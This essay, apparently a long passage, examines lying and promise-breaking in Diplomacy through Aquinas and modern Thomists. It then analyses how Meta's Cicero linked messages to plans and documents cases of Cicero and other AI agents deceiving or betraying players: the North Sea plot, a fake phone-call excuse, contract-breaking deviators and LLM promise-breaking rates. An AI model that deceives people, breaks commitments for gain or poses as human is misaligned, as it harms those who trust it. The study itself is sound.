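A player who accepts both this and the custom of the game may stab an ally but may not lie to him. If Turkey tells Russia that it will stay out of the Black Sea, and means it, Turkey can change its mind and attack the next year without wronging anyone. If Turkey is already planning the attack, saying so is a sin, even though Russia agreed to put up with such lies. Most players would find this backwards, since Russia loses a fleet to the attack and not to the lie.

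The sin would usually be a small one. Aquinas sorts lies by their purpose into pernicious lies, told to harm, useful lies, told for some advantage, and humorous lies, told to amuse. A lie is mortal if the speaker means to harm someone's person, wealth or reputation, or if it misleads him about something that bears on his good, such as science or morals. It isn't mortal in itself if it deceives him about a particular fact that doesn't matter to him. The position of a fleet in Diplomacy matters only until the game ends, so a lie about it is presumably venial.

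Aquinas holds that telling a lie in fun reduces the fault without removing it. He considers the objection that joking lies can't be sins because nobody believes them, and replies that such a lie is still deceptive by the kind of act it is, even though the speaker doesn't mean to deceive and, given the way he tells it, doesn't. Augustine is more lenient about the definition. In *On Lying*, he says that jokes "have never been accounted lies", because the joker's tone and mood make it obvious that he means no deceit, but he leaves open whether people of perfect virtue should make them. A modern summary of Aquinas from the Catholic Treasury Network also says that a joking lie often isn't really a lie, since neither side takes it as a serious statement.

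None of this much helps a player who lies in Diplomacy, because he tries to sound serious, and the lie would fail if his tone revealed it.

### Whether talk in a game is assertion

To escape the charge of lying, a player would have to show that he isn't asserting anything. *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying* takes the kind of expression involved in truthfulness and lying to be assertion (*enuntiatio* in Aquinas's Latin). An actor who says that he is the Prince of Denmark asserts nothing, so he doesn't lie.

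In *ASK FATHER*, Ferguson, a priest answering a reader of a Catholic blog, takes a similar view of cockroach poker. In that game, a player lays a card face down in front of someone and names the animal on it, truthfully or not, and the other player has to judge whether he is lying. Ferguson doubts that there is an intent to deceive when everyone knows that deception is part of the game. He sees no sin, especially if all the players hear the instructions at the start.

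His reason is slightly wrong, since a player who calls a cockroach a frog hopes to fool somebody. A better reason would be that calling out "frog" is a move, like laying down the card. A reader of the blog pointed out in reply that Aquinas counts joking lies as sins.

The fullest recent defense of such bluffing comes from a Dominican at the University of Santo Tomas in Manila. Austriaco (2025), in *Not Every Deliberately Willed Spoken Falsehood Is a Lie*, recalls arriving in the United States as a student and telling someone who had asked "How are you doing?" that he wasn't well. The other student's discomfort taught him that the words were a greeting, and that the right answer was "Pretty good", whatever the truth. He builds an argument on cases like this:

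1. Aquinas condemns lying because it turns speech away from its proper end, which is to reveal the speaker's mind.
2. But speech by nature has several ends. People also use it to greet, encourage, command and commit themselves.
3. What the speaker is doing with the words, which the context usually makes clear, determines the end of a particular utterance.
4. Only assertions have the end of revealing the speaker's mind, so only assertions can be lies.
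5. In a bluffing game, everyone knows that the players are speaking in order to win.
6. So they assert nothing, and while they play they can't lie.

Austriaco bases his claim that speech has several ends on the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who classified the things people do with words, and on studies of other primates. Female baboons, for example, grunt quietly to former opponents to make peace. His example of a bluffing game is Balderdash, in which players invent convincing definitions of obscure words. He then extends the argument to wartime spies and to people hiding Jews from the Gestapo.

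Austriaco discusses three other Thomists who would disagree with part of this. John Skalko agrees that speech has other purposes but thinks they must stay subordinate to conveying what is on the speaker's mind. Stewart Clem accepts that jokes, acting and imaginative play aren't lies, but doesn't extend this to the Gestapo case. Christopher Tollefsen permits bluffing in games because a person who expects a bluff isn't a dupe, but he allows a player to deceive only by saying something true that will lead the other player to a false conclusion.

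Skalko also finds it strange that, on such a theory, someone who can't lie to the Gestapo about the people she is hiding can't tell the truth about them either. Austriaco answers that the context can change several times within one conversation. If the agent asks her the time, and both know that it has nothing to do with their contest, she lies by giving him the wrong hour.

This answer works less well for Diplomacy than for Balderdash. Balderdash players never need to believe one another's definitions, but Russia can't support an Austrian attack on Bulgaria unless Austria truthfully tells Russia that the attack is coming. Such messages reveal the speaker's mind, and in the games that Peskov and colleagues studied, truthful messages outnumbered lies by about twenty to one. Austriaco could say that an honest message is an assertion and a false one is a move in the game. But the two may be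 identical word for word, and the liar succeeds only if his ally mistakes the false message for an honest one.

One of Austriaco's examples makes the difficulty worse. A librarian who wants people to leave announces that the library is closing. If it isn't closing, he says, she has lied, since she was also making an assertion. The Austrian player does the same by falsely announcing an attack on Bulgaria so that Russia will waste an army supporting it. Unlike the library's patrons, the Russian player agreed to a game. So the theory works only if that agreement turns what would otherwise be an assertion into something else, and a strict Thomist like Skalko will deny that it can.

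Even if Austriaco is right, he has shown only that the player isn't a liar. Searle puts promises in a separate class from assertions, and Austriaco grants that other kinds of speech can still be unjust. A player who wants to excuse a stab therefore still has to show that he made no promise or that his ally released him from it.

Players who aren't persuaded can follow Tollefsen and mislead one another only with true statements, though this needs care. White recommends withholding information instead of inventing it. In White's example, Germany has written to Austria that it plans to keep Russia out of Sweden. Russia asks Austria what Germany plans to do, and Austria replies that they discussed only non-aggression. That answer is false, because Germany's letter was about Sweden. Austria could have said that they had discussed non-aggression, without claiming that they had discussed nothing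 else.

Munro takes the opposite view and calls lying in Diplomacy an act of integrity. He reasons that integrity means wholeness, and that a player who uses all the game's tools is playing the whole game. Tollefsen thinks that lying damages integrity because it divides the inner self from the outer one. Munro's argument doesn't address this kind of wholeness, since using every available tool makes a player thorough, as it would a burglar, without uniting his inner and outer selves.

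### Newcomers

The defenses of stabbing all depend on the players knowing what they have agreed to. Suppose a newcomer has heard that agreements aren't binding but thinks this only means there is no penalty for breaking them. A veteran playing Turkey sees the misunderstanding and promises him peace anyway. The newcomer hasn't knowingly released anyone from keeping their word, and he takes the promise as a real one.

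Herzog distinguishes catching people off guard from exploiting their genuine ignorance of the norms, and thinks an appeal to consent can't excuse exploiting that ignorance. Grisez says that someone who deliberately neglects a convention required for a binding promise is guilty of deception, because he is simulating a promise. If Lessius was right that a pretended promise binds, Turkey must also keep the peace it has promised. Turkey can avoid these problems by explaining, before bargaining, how people at this table treat agreements. Black gives newcomers such a warning by telling them to break an alliance at the right time, because otherwise their ally will.

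Even experienced players may not know the norms of a new group. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay warned that two groups can understand the game differently and both call it Diplomacy. Another, who had played dozens of games in college, thought it wrong to carry vengeance from one game into the next, as Alexander deliberately does to discourage betrayal. Herzog thinks that misleading people about the norms can be a fault even when it is unintentional, if it comes from inattention. So a player who joins an unfamiliar group, or welcomes a newcomer to his own, has some reason to ask what the others expect before the game begins.

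### A side contract and a sworn border

Alexander once won a game of Diplomacy with an alliance sworn inside another game. He was playing Britain, and a friend was playing France. Both also belonged to a medieval role-playing game in which they held land and the king enforced any oath that a noble had witnessed. There they swore to be permanent allies in Diplomacy, on pain of losing their lands and titles. France could then let Britain occupy Brest, a French home center, to convince Germany that the two were at war, a risk that hardly any ordinary ally would take.

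The usual excuses for betrayal in Diplomacy don't apply to this contract. The two players made it elsewhere to escape the game's rule that no agreement is binding, and they named a penalty and wanted someone to impose it. If they were entitled to make such a contract, it bound them.

Whether they were entitled to make the contract depends on the other players, who had joined a game in which any alliance might break. Alexander says the contract lost him a friend and led to accusations of cheating. Several of his readers agreed with the accusers, and one compared the arrangement to loaded dice. Another replied that Diplomacy merely fails to provide enforceable contracts, so a player who finds a way to make one has earned the advantage.

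If the contract was cheating, it was a promise to do something wrong, and no such promise binds. Even then, France would not have been entitled to launch a surprise attack on an ally who still trusted the contract. France should first have told Britain that the contract was over. Both could then have gone back to planning surprise attacks on each other, as the other players did.

In another game, on a larger map, Alexander played Italy and a conservative, religious friend played India. Alexander asked him to swear "in the name of God and your sacred honor" not to attack. The friend swore, and each moved his forces away from their border. One reader objected that God would surely know that only the character in the game had sworn. That seems wrong about this oath, because Alexander asked for it based on what he knew about the man playing India, and that man swore it himself.

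A Catholic should probably have refused to swear. In the Thomistic Institute's *Of Oaths*, Aquinas says that calling God to witness for a trifling reason shows little reverence, and that a good oath needs an urgent reason. A stalemate in the Indian Ocean on a game board does not seem urgent enough. Still, someone who has rashly sworn to do something harmless seems to be bound by the oath.

Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, an oath takes on the nature and conditions of the act it accompanies, so swearing wouldn't by itself turn table talk into a commitment. Alexander's friend meant to commit himself, and the oath made the commitment more serious. Alexander could have released him at any time, because the obligation ends when the person who benefits from the oath waives it.

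### A friend's word, and a promise to finish

Players can also step outside the game less formally. Austria might tell Italy to forget the game for a moment and say, "I give you my word as a friend that I won't attack Venice." This is a promise made outside the game, although it concerns a move on the board. Austria has expressly accepted a responsibility that Italy would otherwise have discounted because of the rule. Italy hasn't released Austria from that responsibility, because the Italian player gave up only his claims against a rival power by joining the game and can't be presumed to have given up claims against a friend.

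A hardened player will say that declaring a promise binding is another move, and a good one. If nothing said at the table binds, that declaration doesn't either. Players do use stories about their private lives as a tactic. In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues studied, Germany gained Austria's trust with an invented story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine.

But the rule can't cover everything people say during the evening. If the player running Austria promises, in the middle of negotiations, to drive Italy's player home afterward, he has to do it. Players can therefore speak as themselves at the table, and a player who does so to get trust he couldn't get in his role must keep his promise.

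If he never meant to keep his word, he has also lied, and Austriaco's theory does little to excuse him, because he deliberately changed the context from a game to a friendship. The Boy Scout story looks like an ordinary lie for the same reason. Grisez judges the gravity of a broken promise partly by the relationship between the people and partly by the loss. The loss of Venice is small, but the loss of the friendship may not be. A player should keep his friendship out of the negotiations if he isn't sure he can resist taking Venice, or if he thinks a private guarantee would be unfair to the other five players.

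The rule about negotiations doesn't cover a promise to finish the game, which isn't about moves. Players usually make that promise to the whole table before they start, if only by agreeing to a date and a rough length. The others rely on it, because a player who walks out leaves his centers to whichever neighbor is closest. White recalls discouraging one player running Italy so much that he left early, and White's Austrian troops then took over the country. In the two games The Cove describes, almost all the players facing defeat gave up. Peskov and colleagues made most of the players' pay depend on finishing, to encourage complete games.

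Losing doesn't justify leaving the game, since everyone who promised to finish knew that he might lose. Grisez's exception for unforeseen and unfair burdens would cover a player whose child falls ill. A bored player needs the consent of everyone still in the game to leave, not just his ally.

A player may also stay in the game but stop trying to win. After Turkey betrayed him in one game, Alexander invited Germany, Turkey's biggest rival, to take over his territory, and used his remaining forces to support German attacks on Turkey. If he had promised to finish the game, he kept that promise, unless his group had understood it as a promise to keep playing in his own interest.

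## How Cicero's messages were tied to its moves

When a human player breaks an agreement, often only he knows whether he ever meant to keep it. Cicero's broken agreements require less guesswork because Meta published how the program turned plans into messages and chose its final orders.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero's language model is small by later standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, what connects it to the planning engine, or planner, is an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. During each negotiating period, the program repeated these steps:

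1. The planner predicted what the other six players would do, based on the board and on Cicero's conversations with them.
2. It chose the orders that would do best against those predictions, with a small allowance for what Cicero had already said.
3. For the player Cicero was about to address, it looked at the orders that player might plausibly give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
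4. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit this pair of plans.
5. Filters discarded some of the candidates, and Cicero sent one of the others.
6. Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, the planner started again. At the end of the turn, Cicero played the orders in its latest intent.

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy, and its planner chooses to move into Bulgaria with Austrian support. The language model might then write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" If Austria replies that it needs its army elsewhere, the planner may drop the move, and the next message will reflect the new plan.

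The planner considered many possible orders for the other players but settled on a single set for Cicero. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they did this to keep the program's words consistent with its behavior. Cicero's designers gave it only the plan it would act on, without the second plan that a human liar talks about.

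The planner chose moves only for the current turn. An intent also included moves for later turns, but to save time, the designers had another model fill those in by imitating what people tend to discuss in similar positions. If Cicero, playing Austria, told Italy that it would leave Venice alone this season and next, the promise for this season was based on orders it was about to give, while the promise for next season was based on a guess about how people talk. The planner would decide about Venice again next season.

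Even within a turn, Cicero's messages could lag behind its plan. The online games allowed five minutes for each negotiation, so Meta ran Cicero's conversation with each player on a separate machine. A message to England could therefore reflect a plan that Cicero had already changed in response to Germany's latest message.

### Learning honest speech from players who lied

The language model learned to negotiate from 40,408 games played by people on the website webDiplomacy, which included almost 13 million messages. To make it write from intents, the researchers had to pair each message with the intent behind it. The website had recorded only players' messages and final orders, and a player's orders might not match his message if he had lied or later changed his mind. A model trained on such mismatched pairs would have learned to write "I'll support you into Belgium" when it intended to attack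 Belgium itself.

The researchers trained a separate model to infer which orders a message implied. To remove the turns in which players' words and orders seemed furthest apart, they estimated how likely it was that somebody would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They called the rest the "truthful" subset. When the model labeled a message, its input was the conversation up to that point, followed by an invented line from each player confirming the orders. On 194 messages that the researchers had labeled by hand, the model's orders included the right ones 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

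This labeling model was trained only on the truthful subset. The language model that wrote Cicero's messages was also trained on lies, but each lie was labeled as though the sender had meant it. A false offer to support an attack on Belgium thus served as an example of how a player talks when he does plan to support one.

This training taught Cicero to match its messages to its plan at the time it sent them, but not to keep to the plan afterward. A player might write "you lied to me last turn" either when an ally lied or when the ally made a sincere promise and then broke it. The researchers' score could not distinguish the two cases, but labeling messages did not require that distinction.

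Two expert players on the research team judged messages that Cicero's language model had written for 126 situations. Before any filtering, they found 93% of the messages consistent with the planned moves, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but no intents.

### What the filters removed

Most of the filtering was for nonsense, such as impossible moves and wrong place names. Sixteen classifiers screened for these errors, and in the league games they rejected about 53% of the messages they checked. Another filter screened for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. It estimated how likely the planned orders would seem to someone who had read the message, and discarded the message if it made those orders seem clearly less likely. The researchers tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an earlier version of the program. Twenty of those messages contradicted the plan, and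 the filter caught 13 of them (65%).

The most controversial filter discarded messages that would have put Cicero at a disadvantage. A program that writes only from its real plans will sometimes tell a player that it is about to attack them. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing that you will play rock in rock-paper-scissors. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter predicted how the recipient would respond and estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would do. If the estimates for the best and worst messages differed enough, the filter dropped the bottom three, and Cicero chose at random from the other five. The designers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

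*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero deceived through this filter, because it removed messages revealing hostile plans and let cooperative ones through. That seems partly right. Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to take Belgium from Germany. If three of the eight candidate messages mention the attack, the filter will probably remove them, and Germany may get a question about Russia instead. Aquinas would call this hiding a plan, which he allows even in an ambush.

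The filter that protected Cicero's plans did not invent lies, but it would have given a high score to a false message such as "I won't touch Belgium" if Germany was likely to believe it, since Germany might then leave Belgium undefended. Only the filter for contradictions could have blocked that message, and it missed about a third of contradictions. The language model's training data also contained few honest messages from attackers to their victims, because people seldom write them.

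### The results, and what Meta claimed

Cicero played in a league whose games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. If no one had won by then, players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers they held, which disproportionately rewarded large powers. An average player would score one seventh, or 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% over its 40 games, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

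Meta's researchers were proud that Cicero had done this in a game full of dishonesty. They wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so "largely" was fair if it referred to how well its messages matched its plans.

Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further on Twitter in November 2022, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages corresponded to actions it currently planned to take. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) cites this part of the post to argue that Cicero broke its agreements. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes what came next: "However, sometimes it changes its mind…". That December, the team said on Reddit, posting as MetaAI_Official,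 that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed because it "may change its mind", but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

These statements answer a charge of lying but not one of faithlessness, because they point to what the speaker planned when he spoke, much as Aquinas did in defending Saint Paul. Lewis's word "backstab" blurs the difference, since a player can plan a stab all along or think of it a minute beforehand. His claim holds only if backstabbing means planning the betrayal before making the promise. Park and colleagues also blur the difference, but by making Meta's claim broader. Their main text says Meta claimed that Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies, and leaves out both "designed to" and Lewis's admission that Cicero changed its mind.

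Meta presented Cicero's honesty as useful in play and never claimed it was an end in itself. Its page about the games has a heading "Using honesty as a tactic", and the team answered on Reddit that the best players seldom lie because lying destroys trust.

### How much an earlier promise weighed

Cicero's final choice of orders shows what its earlier words were worth. From the sets of orders it was considering, it chose the set *a* with the highest value of

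*u*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is the final score that Cicero could expect after playing *a*. Brown and colleagues put it on a scale where 1 is the maximum and the average player gets one seventh, about 0.143. In the second term, *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player in Cicero's position would give those orders, given the board and the messages between Cicero and the other players. If people usually keep a truce they have just agreed to, orders that keep it have a high *τ*. The constant λ, which the designers set at 0.003, determines how much *τ* matters.

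Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, has promised Italy to stay out of Venice. Assume that the model gives keeping the deal a probability of 0.90 and attacking Venice a probability of 0.01. The conversation then favors keeping the deal by

0.003 × (log 0.90 − log 0.01) = 0.003 × 4.50 = 0.0135

Cicero keeps its word unless attacking Venice would raise its expected score by more than 0.0135, in which case it attacks.

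The promise carries little weight compared with the gain from taking Venice. Imagine the last turn of a game in which Cicero has eight centers, Italy has seven, and the other players have six, five, four, three and one. The squares of these numbers add up to 200, so Cicero's share is 64/200, or 0.320. If Cicero takes Venice, it has nine centers to Italy's six, and its share rises to 81/204, or 0.397. The gain of 0.077 is more than five times the weight of the promise. Cicero would attack even with a one-in-five chance of success, provided that a failed attack did not lower its share.

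A more solemn promise would hardly have helped Italy. Because the formula uses a logarithm, making the attack ten times less likely lowers its score by only 0.007. In this example, Venice would be safe only if keeping the deal were more than a hundred billion times as likely as attacking. Another safeguard was that the planner compared only 35 possible sets of orders for each player, favoring those that were likeliest given the conversation, so it might leave out a very strange betrayal. But marching into an undefended neighboring center is an ordinary move in Diplomacy, so this limit probably wouldn't exclude it.

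The second term measures whether Cicero is doing what people would do, not whether it is keeping its promises. In a position where most people would stab an ally despite having given their word, *τ* is higher for the stab, and the term counts against keeping the promise. The term worked as a tiebreaker. Brown and colleagues say that Cicero preferred to be consistent with its dialogue when several moves had similar predicted values.

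When Cicero predicted other players' moves, it allowed for the possibility that they would follow the conversation much more closely than it did, using values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the same conversation about Venice would weigh 1.35, more than the value of winning the whole game. The researchers say they gave Cicero a smaller λ so that it could depart more freely from the most likely human move when that move was a poor one. They multiplied the λ values by ten on the first turn to make the openings more varied. If that also applied to Cicero's final choice, a promise weighed 0.135 in the spring of 1901 and 0.0135 afterward.

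A human player who doesn't care about fidelity may still keep his word to protect his reputation. Cicero's formula gave little weight to that motive either. The model that estimated *u* took the board and recent orders as input, but none of the conversations. The researchers acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only for the current turn and did not model how its words might affect its relationships later in the game. If Cicero took Venice, Italy's likely revenge counted against the move only to the extent that it could be predicted from the pieces.

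Cicero therefore had current plans, but nothing that worked as a commitment. An intent resembles what Aquinas calls a purpose, which binds nobody until it becomes a promise. To make anything like a promise, Cicero would have needed some part of its program that persisted through the next recalculation and penalized breaking an agreement more heavily than an ordinary change of plan. It kept its old messages, but used them only as evidence about what people would do next.

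The LessWrong essay similarly argues that Cicero's messages and intents agreed so briefly that they were hardly consistent. We normally expect an intention to have some stability, and someone who reverses himself every few seconds doesn't seem to intend much. The essay also reports a commenter's suggestion that when Cicero wrote "I will keep Gal a DMZ" (a promise to leave Galicia empty), it was only producing the phrase that winning players use in such a position. That seems about right for later turns, but it understates the link between messages and moves in the current turn, because the wording depended on orders the planner had actually chosen.

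### Programs that sign contracts

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took nearly the opposite approach in December 2022, with programs that couldn't chat but could make agreements that limited what they did next. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) defines a contract between two players as a pair of restrictions on their legal orders for the coming turn. A contract might forbid an army in the Ruhr to enter Burgundy and require another in Piedmont to move to Marseilles. In one version of the system, players could agree only to a standard peace, under which neither attacked the other's units or supply centers. In the other, a contract specified every order both sides would give.

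The researchers first made contracts unbreakable. Programs that could sign full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that couldn't communicate. With the peace contract, the advantage was at most 56%. Signing worked as a commitment because it removed the forbidden orders from the set a program could choose from. The commitment lasted only one turn, like every decision from Cicero's planner.

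*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) also describes programs that could break their contracts. Simple Deviators signed contracts and ignored them, and they won almost three times as often as programs that always complied. Conditional Deviators assumed that their partners would honor the contract and worked out the best orders against that, which is how a player plans a stab, or betrayal. They won by an even larger margin.

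Two kinds of defense reduced the advantage of breaking contracts. One program stopped dealing with any player that had broken a contract with it. Another, the Sanctioning Agent, changed its own goals and tried to make the offender do worse. When most players punished breaches, Simple Deviators won less often than programs that kept their contracts.

Finally, the researchers let a deviator adapt to the Sanctioning Agents over many games. It learned to honor more than 99.7% of its contracts. It broke the few others late in the game, when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little in return, and this gave it a slight advantage overall. Punishing also hurt the punisher, so a population of Sanctioning Agents was not completely stable once its members could learn too.

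The program kept 99.7% of its agreements, a record most players would value in a human ally, but it did so because breaking a contract had come to put it at a disadvantage. White similarly kept his word to Russia for three years while it was useful. A weak ally, who most needs others to keep their promises, had the least protection because it could not retaliate.

### General language models at the table

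Cicero needed years of human games and a specially built planner. More recent experiments have used general-purpose language models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes the board in words and has a model negotiate and write orders without any training for Diplomacy. The same model writes the messages and plans the moves. Its input also includes past orders, its ratings of the other players as friends or enemies, and a private diary. A promise can therefore remain in the input as text from one turn to the next, but nothing requires the model to act on it.

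To see how often models kept their promises, the researchers studied eight games by each of four models playing France. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out France's promises, and another checked them against the orders that immediately followed. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and it depended heavily on what the model had promised.

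| Model | Broken promises to stay neutral | Broken non-aggression promises | Broken promises of a joint attack | Broken promises of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that required little of them and broke those that would have limited their freedom. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order for the right unit. In the researchers' wider tests, between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Some of these betrayals were probably mistakes, like that of the Russian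 player who forgot about his army in Prussia.

The judging was also rough. Three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time on a sample of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The judges compared messages with orders, so the figures don't separate promises that were lies from those broken after a change of mind. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

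Weak evidence suggests that agreements can restrain such models. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even when it had a large army. It clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when neither could negotiate, but the two scored almost the same when both could. The researchers hypothesize that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2 may also have gained more from negotiation.

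## The alliances Cicero broke, and what kind of wrong each would be

Park and colleagues read the transcripts of Cicero's games, which Meta had published, to check whether the program was as honest as its makers had said. They posted their findings in 2023, and the journal *Patterns* published a version in 2024. In their view, an honest commitment requires the speaker to be honest when making it and then to uphold it. Aquinas makes the same distinction when he separates lying from faithlessness. Park and colleagues say that Cicero failed on both counts, and they describe four cases.

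They chose the four cases as examples of what they call numerous deceptions, and they didn't count the promises Cicero kept. Two of the cases come from the same game. They credit another to a writer named Belfield, and the last to Emily Dinan, one of the researchers who built Cicero.

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a program to have beliefs or goals, so one can apply it without knowing what Cicero was planning. But the paper also says that in one case Cicero made a commitment it "never intended to keep", which would make the commitment a lying promise. Supporting that claim requires evidence about Cicero's plan as well as about the effect on its victim.

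### The promise about the North Sea

Cicero was playing France in this game, number 438141. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article by the same researchers, adds that people were playing England and Germany. Park and colleagues gave the order of events in a summary they published in December 2023:

1. Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England held.
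2. Germany agreed to invade.
3. Cicero offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea", which would help England defend it.
4. England happily accepted.
5. Cicero told Germany to go ahead, adding that "England thinks I'm supporting him."

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. Meta's team had already offered a general defense in a Reddit Q&A the previous December, where a researcher named Goff, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said one could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Unlike Park and colleagues, Goff had watched the program's plans from the inside, but he wasn't talking about this game.

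The order of the messages doesn't refute him, because Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message. For his defense to work here, Cicero must have changed its plan twice. It would have had to plan an attack with Germany, switch to supporting the English fleet when it wrote to England, and drop that support before it wrote to Germany again.

That would be hard to believe of a person, but it is somewhat easier to believe of Cicero. Brown and colleagues explain that before planning each message, the program added to the orders it was considering one set of the kind that people would discuss at that point in the conversation. When Cicero turned to England, support for the English fleet could well have been in that set. It would still have needed a good expected score, since the conversation counted for little in the final choice. But if the French fleet had no much better move,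 the two plans might have been nearly tied, and one new message could have decided between them.

It is also possible that Cicero's own orders never changed. The move to the North Sea may have been only Germany's part of the intent, while the French fleet was going somewhere else all along. The promise to England would then have contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent, and the filter for contradictions must have missed it. Brown and colleagues say their language model often contradicted what it had written to other players, and they print an example of Cicero contradicting one of its earlier messages. The filter against disadvantageous messages might even have favored the promise.

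Or Cicero may have been offering help on a later turn, about which its planner had decided nothing.

The final message to Germany, which describes England's mistake, shows that Cicero's plan no longer included support for England by then, but not whether it had a few minutes earlier. The message looks like the best evidence of a scheme because a person could hardly write it without knowing that he had misled England. But the language model's input included Cicero's conversations with all six other players. Once the plan no longer included the support, a model trained on thousands of human games could have produced that sentence from the transcript alone.

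Park and colleagues quote the messages but don't report the orders that followed. If Cicero supported the English fleet, it kept its promise to England and tricked Germany.

Meta doesn't seem to have defended Cicero's conduct in this game. When the news agency AFP reported the findings in 2024, the company did not contest them and called Cicero "purely a research project", according to SpaceDaily's version of the report. Later writers have mostly accepted the charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls the episode premeditated deception, but cites Park and colleagues and adds no new evidence.

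### The demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both would leave empty, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. The agreement came before the plot, so the claim that Cicero changed its mind fits this sequence much better. When Cicero accepted the zone, its orders for that turn may well have kept French units out.

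But players usually expect a demilitarized zone to last for more than one turn, and Cicero can't have changed its plan for later turns, because it had never made one. Proposing an attack is also not the same as making one. Cicero could have attacked England elsewhere and left the zone empty, although England would have had good reason to call that a trick.

The third case comes from a different game. Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, then broke it by attacking. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take the "guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

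If that was the real reason, Cicero had planned to keep the agreement until it came to expect an attack. But its answer is poor evidence of the reason, because the language model received Cicero's planned orders, the state of the board and the earlier conversations, but not the planner's estimates behind those orders. Brown and colleagues say the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complicated set of moves. They trained some of their filters on invented explanations, written to follow openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because". Cicero's answer to Russia was probably what a human player would have said in the same position.

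It could still be true by coincidence. The planner did predict Russia's orders, and if it gave an attack on Austria a high probability, that prediction would have reduced the expected loss from breaking the agreement. But the planner might equally have attacked Russia while predicting that it would stay peaceful, because Russia had left something undefended.

### The phone call

The fourth case involves no alliance. Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped Cicero's position, because the other player would have been more likely to trust a person with a girlfriend.

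The defense that Cicero based its messages on its current plan doesn't apply to this message, because the plan contained only orders for armies and fleets and couldn't make a statement about a phone call true or false. The filters were also unlikely to catch the message, because people often make such excuses.

The player also had no particular reason to doubt it. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a program until the experiment was over. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that they expected players to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without negotiation, some players had said they tried to identify the program so that they could attack it.

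### What the program's records would have to show

The first three cases depend on what Cicero was planning when it sent particular messages. Finding this out would require the intent behind each message, the time the planner produced that intent, and the orders Cicero finally gave. The time matters because Cicero's messages could lag behind its plan.

The North Sea case depends mainly on the recorded intent behind the promise to England. If Cicero's planned orders when it sent the message included support for the English fleet, Goff's defense holds for that message. If they sent the French fleet elsewhere, the message was false when Cicero sent it. If the support appeared only among the moves for a later turn, Cicero had made no decision to back the promise. Judging the Russian case would also require the planner's predictions, which would show whether it actually predicted a stab.

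Researchers can keep records of this kind. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents in games they ran themselves, about one for every eight messages Cicero sent. They used the intents to measure persuasion, not to check whether Cicero's messages were true. An investigator of the North Sea case would need a logged intent for every message.

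Meta also released Cicero's code, so someone could recreate the position just before the promise and run the planner many times. If Cicero planned to support England in half of the reruns, a double change of plan would be believable. If it almost never did, the promise was probably false from the start. Reruns could give only a probability, though, because the original plan may have depended on chance. In related work, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the part of Cicero that estimates a position's value to detect offers that look too good to be true.

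### How often Cicero broke its word

Four cases can show that Cicero broke agreements, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the frequency in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew in advance that a program was taking part. They received at least $70 for a game of about three hours, with ten minutes for each turn.

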